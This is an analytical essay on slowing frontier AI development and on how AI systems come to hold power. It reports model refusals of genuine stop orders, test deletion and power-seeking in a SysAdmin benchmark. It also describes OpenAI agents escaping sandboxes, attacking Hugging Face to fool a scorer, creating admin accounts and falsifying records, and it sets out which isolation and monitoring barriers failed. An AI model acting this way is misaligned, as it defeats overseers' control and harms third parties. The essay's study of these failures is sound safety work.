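Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, so computing power is the most tangible thing to control. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off China's remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Remote access matters because a company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them over the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. To enforce such controls, officials must know where chips go and who is using them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect monitoring of data centres to become impractical as training gets cheaper.

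Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to train or release a model. Amodei proposed legislation with several features of such a system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026, in Japanese), government agencies or approved third parties would test frontier models, and the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of any model that posed unacceptable risks or lacked safeguards to match its capabilities. This would only work if the testers could recognise a dangerous model, which is difficult when models can tell they are being tested. Criminals and foreign developers could also ignore the licensing requirement.

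The same proposal includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later ones. This would have little effect while each generation takes many months to develop, but it would matter if AI shortened the cycle to weeks. With a 90-day wait, only about four generations a year could each help to build the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. The limit's effect would depend heavily on how "significantly more capable" is defined, since a company could split one large improvement into several small ones. Anthropic exempts safety research, which can be hard to separate from work that makes models more capable.

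Release restrictions keep a model on its developer's servers or limit it to selected users. They require tight security, because anyone who steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it. Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Even with perfect security, restrictions can't keep those abilities from the public if a rival publishes an equivalent model.

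Developers could also agree to pause together. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. Each participant would need to know that the others had really stopped. To address this, Amodei proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. American competition law is another obstacle. Such an agreement could count as competitors conspiring to restrict output or slow innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The existing exemption for joint research gives only partial protection, so the companies would probably need government support or a new exemption from Congress.

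### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to reject nonproliferation, including licences to build powerful AI and bans on open-weight models. They compare this approach with controlling nuclear weapons, which has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That system was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They see no equivalent for AI. Many organisations have published their complete code, data and training methods, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost of using them.

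Access to advanced chips limits who can train the next frontier model, and MIRI's off switch depends on tracking those chips. Chips may seem equivalent to uranium, but every bomb needs its own uranium, while anyone can copy a trained model as a file and run it on far less hardware than it took to train. Chip controls are therefore better at slowing the growth of capability than at containing capability that already exists. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view, calling export controls on chips a modest intervention that may help a country keep its lead, but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible.

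Critics also object that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. If someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the protection disappears all at once, and a society that relied on it will have neglected its other defences. Having fewer developers would also concentrate the market, so more products would share the same flaws and only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

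Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a centralised approach can increase the power of AI systems. A developer that doesn't trust its users may give the model more autonomy, by letting it make safety decisions, and more access to data for making them, such as a user's search history.

Their political objection is that enforcement would keep escalating. To stop capabilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would face the same demands with each new technology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. They point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. But court rulings and executive action eventually reversed those restrictions, which weakens their prediction by showing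 that governments can give up such powers, though it may take years.

### Thompson's challenge and the reply

In May 2026 the writer Derek Thompson examined the normal-technology view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He praised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and agreed that average growth and low unemployment fitted their view. But he asked what would follow if they were wrong about recursive self-improvement, since no earlier technology has redesigned itself. Cars, he wrote, "did not transform themselves into fighter jets". He also argued that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, and that this would justify "extraordinary" rules against selling products that are too dangerous.

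Kapoor and Narayanan, replying through the Knight First Amendment Institute, complained that Thompson had left the rules vague. They offered three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, it burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger they think the justification must be. They rate voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and say it could give defenders time to prepare. They ask anyone who wants to go further to specify where the restrictions would end.

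They also concede that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government has a poor record at all of these. They call restrictions on AI companies "tractable" because a president can impose them alone. But they expect nonproliferation to remove little risk for the effort, even if it is easy to order.

Their reply is convincing about misuse, where the danger grows with the number of people who have a capable model, but it doesn't address recursive self-improvement. If a model can help build a more dangerous successor, the danger may begin inside the leading company, before anyone else has a copy. Objections to restricting who can have the model are not reasons against slowing the leading company down.

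### How much time restriction buys

Withholding a model delays public access to its capabilities until someone publishes an equivalent. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 3 to 12 months, which gives a rough upper limit on the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the gap between the frontier and what is publicly available is "at most a few months". Their figure counts closed models as publicly available if people can pay to use them. Companies can monitor and withdraw that access, so the wait for a model that nobody can withdraw may be longer.

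A few months' delay could help people repair software before attackers get the same tools. But the estimates give no reason to expect that restriction alone could keep a capability out of circulation for years.

How much a leading AI developer can slow down depends partly on its lead over rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a leader pauses while its rivals continue at the same speed, it loses a month of lead for each month it pauses, so a six-week pause would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead. The leader would lose less ground if its rivals partly depended on copying it, since they would then slow down too.

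Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead he thinks American companies have over China. They could not delay that long without falling behind unless export controls lengthened their lead or China also slowed down. This is why his plan includes both chip controls and an agreement with Beijing, although the controls make an agreement harder to reach.

### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

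In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow the research but did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't all agree about pacing itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

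Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

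In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's criticism of commercial racing but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company winning the race. Others thought pacing was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

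President Trump refused to slow AI down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins", and Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that he feared losing ground to China. His administration did support some oversight. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei notes that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. But without official support for a slowdown, any agreement between the companies to slow down could still violate competition law.

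China's reaction was also negative. Alberto quotes the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI development. China had reason to be suspicious, since Amodei was asking it to cooperate on safety while trying to deny it chips.

### The training pauses

While governments declined to slow AI down, two companies suspended some of their own training. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Anthropic instead postponed pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

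| Company | Period | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training resumed with stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed without live internet access |
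| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Still on hold in early December |

The August pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company was continuing smaller training runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't say how long the delays were.

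The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to 20 September, which matches the 11-day pause reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired those flaws before resuming training. It now trains frontier models on stored copies of web pages.

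According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

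Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company may slow down as a precaution, because Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues during the delay and will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory in January. Smaller-scale research continued throughout. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, but it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

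These episodes qualify a claim by OpenAI's Leo Gao, who said when he signed the July letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). Two competitors stopped important work on their own, and OpenAI did so within days of a problem. But no developer has yet had to hold back for a year while a rival overtook it. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total, and Anthropic's planned delay is about six weeks. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

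The pauses also did more to make systems safer than to limit capability. OpenAI tightened isolation and removed live internet access from training, and Anthropic made thousands of repairs. Those improvements reduce the power and control factors, and they may last much longer than the delay did. A short pause can therefore be a tractable way to get safety work done even if the next model arrives almost on time. Stopping the growth of capability, as MIRI wants, would require companies to stay paused after finishing the repairs, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have treated the end of the repairs as the signal to resume.

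## How AI systems come to hold power

The training pauses of 2026 did not stop capability from growing, so much depends on the next step in the chain, from capability to power. AI systems can come to hold power in three ways:

- people grant it, by giving a system tools, credentials and decisions because delegation pays;
- a system takes it, by gaining access that nobody authorised;
- people cede it gradually, as institutions come to need human work and judgement less.

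An organisation can refuse to give an AI system access, and a security team can make it harder for the system to gain access without permission, but no single person or company decides whether a whole economy stops depending on people.

### Power that people grant

An AI agent that can send emails, manage a calendar and pay invoices saves its user much more work than one that can only draft emails. Each extra affordance or permission makes the system more useful, so people have a reason to keep widening its access.

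Human approval also costs money. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day, and a clerk who earns $30 an hour needs two minutes to check each one. Checking costs about $1,000 a day. If the agent makes two mistakes a day at $100 each, the firm saves $800 a day by letting it pay refunds without approval. That is sensible if only ordinary mistakes matter, but the calculation leaves out the small chance that someone manipulates the agent into paying thousands of false claims, and any losses that fall on people outside the firm.

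Competition adds to the pressure to give AI systems more control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to those that hand over more control, perhaps until the cautious ones can't compete at all. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, and face few equivalent costs for AI.

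This pressure is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that organisations will wait for proof of reliability, because a company could require a good record and still give a system more access as that record grows.

Governments may grant AI systems power for reasons other than profit. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers a fragile state in a long war. As its institutions lose capacity, leaders could turn to AI systems for intelligence, coordination and decision-making, and time pressure could lead them to deploy systems they would otherwise have tested further. A government might therefore hand over the most power when it is least able to supervise how AI uses it. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and do not quantify it. The scenario depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining highly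 capable AI, and the effect could reverse if AI supports human decision-makers instead of replacing them.

A person or organisation makes each grant of power to an AI system, so interventions can target this route fairly directly. Deployers can limit access, courts and insurers can make careless grants expensive, and governments can decide before a crisis which decisions must stay with people. Alignment makes it safer for AI systems to hold the power they are granted.

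### The instrumental argument

To take power, a system has to do something that nobody authorised. The main theoretical reason to expect this is the instrumental argument, also called instrumental convergence. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and very few are achievable after someone has switched the system off. A system that plans well would therefore have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its final goal, even if nobody had given it a desire for power. For example, an agent whose goal is to solve as many mathematics problems as possible could solve more with extra computers and none if its operators turned it off.

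The argument holds only if the system chooses its actions by their effect on a goal and can recognise an opportunity to gain power. The goal must also be large or long-lasting enough to make extra resources worth the effort of getting them, and the benefit of those resources must not be outweighed by anything else in the system's training.

Critics can challenge each of these assumptions. Many tasks are small and short, and an agent that has to rename a file gains nothing from a second server. Seizing resources also takes effort and might lead people to correct the system, so it may be a bad plan even for a system with no aversion to it. Developers may also be training models that habitually stay within limits, rather than planners that weigh every possible action. Narayanan and Kapoor object on practical grounds that a system that pursued its instructions so single-mindedly would fail at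 minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

These objections suggest that power-seeking isn't inevitable, but they don't show that it is rare. Researchers have to measure how often real models do it.

### The SysAdmin study

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, July 2026) gave models the job of administering a computer that ran Linux, an operating system common on servers. The models had to do routine work such as tightening login rules. Each task was possible without extra power, but extra power offered some apparent advantage. One task was to create an account that could read certain files but not change them. A model that also gave itself permanent administrator rights would count as seeking power.

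Each run consisted of ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Azarm and colleagues ran seven models ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks:

- the baseline, with no added pressure;
- a warning that the model would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests;
- a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts;
- the warning and the notice together.

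An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, about 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models between 0.28% and 1.54%. The highest figure probably overstates deliberate power-seeking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro often invented instructions for later tasks in the queue and then went on to those tasks.

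The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. Before correction, the rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% in the baseline. A simple version of the instrumental argument would predict an increase, although Azarm and colleagues warn that they had too little data to detect small differences.

They also checked that their judge could recognise power-seeking by explicitly telling one model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. It may still have missed subtler cases. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks it cleared, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the study.

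The headline rates also exclude a more worrying result, the models' refusals to stop when ordered. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert that ordered the model to stop and included a code from its original instructions to prove that the order was genuine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately as resistance to goal modification, even though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination.

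The models may have refused out of caution. Opus 4.6 reasoned that an attacker could have stolen the code, and GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message. People who work in security also learn to question unexpected orders. But these orders were genuine. Even if a model isn't seeking power, such a refusal is a control problem because operators can't rely on a stop command that the model may decide is fake.

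Models misbehaved more when they struggled. Power-seeking appeared in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Some models also cheated. GPT-5.2, for example, deleted a test after failing for 15 turns to configure a server. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up after four or five turns, which helps to explain its clean record. Azarm and colleagues concluded that cheating requires ability, pressure to succeed and an unwillingness to accept failure. Their tasks were too short to show what more capable agents might do after days on an impossible problem.

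### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept working on impossible problems for days while taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. In this test, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents.

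Many of the agents had little chance of success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one task left a request for help where other agents could find it, and they began to reply.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the resulting message board by 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available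 GPT-5.6 Sol.

In its technical report, OpenAI says that during the attack, agents ran code on 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of Hugging Face's computers.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Earlier reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, had said that the agents were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets.

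OpenAI was not using that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents sought access to another company's computers as a means to an end, although nobody had asked them to, which fits the instrumental argument. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting information, credentials and access for the group. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information.

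However, the instrumental argument usually concerns one planner with a stable goal, whereas here hundreds of separate agents took up goals from one another. One agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead when another posted "GO", which it treated as permission. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and believes this training led them to collaborate where they shouldn't.

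A small minority of agents refused to take part after recognising that the activity was unethical. Of 533 agents already using the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any important removals. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. Their account of the scale is therefore more reliable than their account of the motives.

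### Which barriers failed

| Barrier | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Isolation between agents | The agents shared an internal service for installing software, and they used it to exchange messages |
| Isolation from the internet | The same service had internet access, and flaws in it gave the agents access too |
| Safeguards used in public products | OpenAI had left them off, partly to measure the models' full abilities |
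| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | OpenAI was not running its monitors on these evaluations |
| Response to early warnings | Staff noticed related activity in May and June but did not stop it |

OpenAI's first two barriers were nominally separate forms of isolation, but they failed together because both relied on the same weak service.

The agents also started with access that OpenAI had granted. When they first left notes for one another in May, they used shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and did not need to exploit any flaw. These credentials let them communicate even though they were not permitted to. Granted power can therefore make further power easier to take, and security reviewers will miss this if they consider only what agents are *supposed* to do with a tool.

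OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised against stopping the run, saying it was unnecessary. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day.

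OpenAI has since estimated what its missing safeguards would have done. In one test, the software and instructions from its public ChatGPT product made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These results suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with measures it already used elsewhere. But the company produced both estimates itself, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards.

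Anthropic, Meta and Google, like OpenAI, disclosed breaches during tests in 2026. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards had appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and link to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber tests.

Better isolation and monitoring can make power harder to take. Alignment can also help directly, because the system itself chooses to use its capabilities to gain unauthorised access. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Test designers can help by removing impossible tasks, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Slowing capability growth would give developers more time to make these changes before agents get better at finding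 new flaws.

### Accumulated power or brief access?

The agents' access outlasted any one agent. When an agent's run ended, its discoveries stayed on the board, and later agents could build on them. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but they turned to OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. On the same day, agents running on a different model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software service. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts its models had created.

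The agents accumulated access, but it did not become lasting power. Most of their work ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending their runs. OpenAI noticed the intrusion into its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, although it found one more version still in use on 29 July.

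The agents' aims were also narrow. One of the main coordinators hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face and the software in its test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found none. A system that sought lasting power would have had reason to keep its access to the servers anyway.

The July attack therefore looks like unauthorised access that built up over days and people could still reverse. But its short duration is weak evidence that the next such incident will be short. Activity had already fallen sharply before Hugging Face shut the agents out, because a large share of them stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. All 11 leading coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone if they had kept running.

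### Power that people cede gradually

People could also lose power without any AI system breaking a rule. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

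AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. A government has less reason to look after its workers if its taxes come from AI profits rather than wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even history's worst regimes depended on people, which left people some influence, and that regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A regime that could run its economy and administration with AI might not face that limit.

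The economic version of the argument starts with consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour, which has stayed at around 60% of output for more than a century. People can buy things mainly because employers need their work and pay them for it. If AI does the work instead, that money stops reaching them unless someone redistributes it.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even grow richer, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. Growth figures would look healthy, so the change could be hard to notice. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

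Losses in one area could then spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence governments and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could eventually leave humanity permanently unable to command resources or influence events.

### Do institutions serve people only because they need them?

Law, affection and self-interest can protect people whose work is no longer needed. Governments support millions of pensioners, partly because pensioners vote and partly because younger people care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves. But pensions come from economies that still depend on workers, so this doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

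Countries that rely on oil revenue are a closer test, because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of them are authoritarian, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument would suggest. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Established institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on its citizens for taxes. But Norway's government still needs human officials, soldiers and engineers, and advanced AI might remove those needs too.

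Another objection is that institutions already don't serve most people very well. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions broadly do, and acknowledge that markets have supported terrible trades, including human trafficking. If institutions are already less responsive than the argument assumes, people have less influence to lose, but they are also less able to resist losing the rest.

Ownership raises a harder problem for the argument. If people own the AI systems, they still receive the profits and businesses still have to produce what they want, so human demand could survive even if wages disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues accept that investments or a universal basic income could keep people comfortable. The outcome would depend on how widely people shared ownership. If a few owners held nearly everything, most people would have lost power to those owners instead of to AI. Even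 those owners might hand their decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, dispute the assumption that it will replace most human work. They expect people to spend more of their working time supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this can preserve human influence, because AI may work too quickly and on too large a scale for people to follow. The labour share was stable when they published in January 2025, so it gave no sign that AI had begun to replace human work generally. But the share might fall only after companies had already reorganised around AI, which would make it a late warning.

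Kulveit and colleagues have good reason to think AI could remove an important protection. Their conclusion that the loss would be worldwide and permanent needs more support. For that to happen, other protections such as elections, property rights and public resistance would have to fail nearly everywhere, and people would have to miss every chance to change course.

Aligning individual systems would do little to prevent this. Limits on access would help only if they applied across whole sectors, for instance by reserving court judgments and military command for people. Broader ownership of AI could protect incomes, and better measures of human influence could show whether it was falling. Slower capability growth would allow more time for such reforms. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, so there is little basis for estimating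 how much risk any of these measures would remove. The measures would probably be easier to adopt early, while governments still need workers and taxpayers who can demand them.

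## Limiting the power that AI systems hold

An organisation can limit an AI system's power by choosing where to use it, which tools to connect it to and which actions to authorise. These limits can reduce harm even when the system's goals are faulty. A shop that keeps little cash in the till can't lose much of it to a dishonest or careless cashier. Narayanan and Kapoor want such limits to be the main protection against loss of control. Apollo Research also recommends them but doubts they will be enough in the long run.

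### The argument for limiting power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on four premises:

1. What AI can do to the world depends on its power, not its intelligence.
2. AI systems will not become much more capable than people who use AI.
3. Organisations will give AI systems consequential access only after the systems have proved reliable in less critical work.
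4. Familiar engineering controls can keep those systems safe without first aligning their goals.

The case for focusing on power starts with human history. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that technology made humanity powerful, and they doubt that anyone can place animals, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project replies that size has no single scale either. A long, thin snake may be larger or smaller than a person depending on the measure, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than both. This reply is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument for limiting power. However intelligent a system is, it can't move money unless it has or can get access to a bank account, or can persuade someone to move the money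 for it.

Whether an AI system could get around limits on its power depends on how far its abilities exceed those of the people guarding it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gap to stay small because the guards will have AI too. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the overall system.

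In many other kinds of work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect chance to hold everyone back about equally. Nobody can forecast every election correctly, because elections are partly random, and they think the best human forecasters are already close to the limit. They think the same about persuasion. This matters for their whole argument, because they say control will be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

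Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that organisations are cautious comes mostly from older kinds of AI. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason organisations have been slow to adopt newer methods. They also expect systems that interpret their goals too literally to fail early. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

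One of their examples partly undercuts this premise. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it used information that wouldn't be available when doctors needed a prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to show why complex models spread slowly in medicine. But hospitals were already using it when these failures came to light, so good test results had been enough to get it adopted.

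The last premise concerns the controls themselves. At one extreme, a person approves every action, which removes much of the benefit of automation and tends to turn the person into a rubber stamp. At the other, operators leave safety decisions to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods between these extremes, many of which engineers already use elsewhere:

- audits, which check before deployment and at intervals afterwards how well a system meets its stated goals;
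- monitoring, which alerts a person when a system departs from expected behaviour;
- fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state;
- circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a preset threshold;
- least privilege, which restricts access to what the task requires;
- reversible actions, which let people undo mistakes.

Some of these interventions depend less on the system's goals than others do. A deceptive system might pass an audit by behaving well while auditors are watching. But a cap on payments works regardless of how the system behaved in testing, as long as the system can't change the cap.

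Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with making language models less harmful and deterring casual misuse, but they don't think a model has enough information to be the main safeguard. When someone asks for a persuasive email, the model can't tell whether it is for marketing or for phishing, which is fraud that tricks people into revealing passwords or other information. The model could guess better with access to the user's personal data, but that access would violate least privilege and create new opportunities for theft.

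### Why Apollo Research starts with access

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research would ideally base safeguards on capability. Developers could set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must add protection. But researchers disagree about which abilities matter. The EU's code of practice and the 2025 International AI Safety Report both mention deception, self-replication and the ability to do AI research, but only the safety report mentions persuasion and offensive hacking. Researchers also disagree about whether a system would need to copy itself to escape control.

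Even companies that had set thresholds were measuring different things. When Stix and colleagues compared them in 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's depended on whether AI had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, so a model could cross one threshold without crossing the other. Separate thresholds can also miss abilities that are fairly harmless alone but dangerous together.

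A company can decide whether its billing software needs a web browser without first settling these questions. Stix and colleagues therefore propose the DAP framework, which covers deployment context, affordances and permissions.

The deployment context is the combination of a system's use and its environment. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects, and if complexity or lack of time makes failures more likely to spread. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps to select targets share an environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues would reject a few uses whatever the benefits, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

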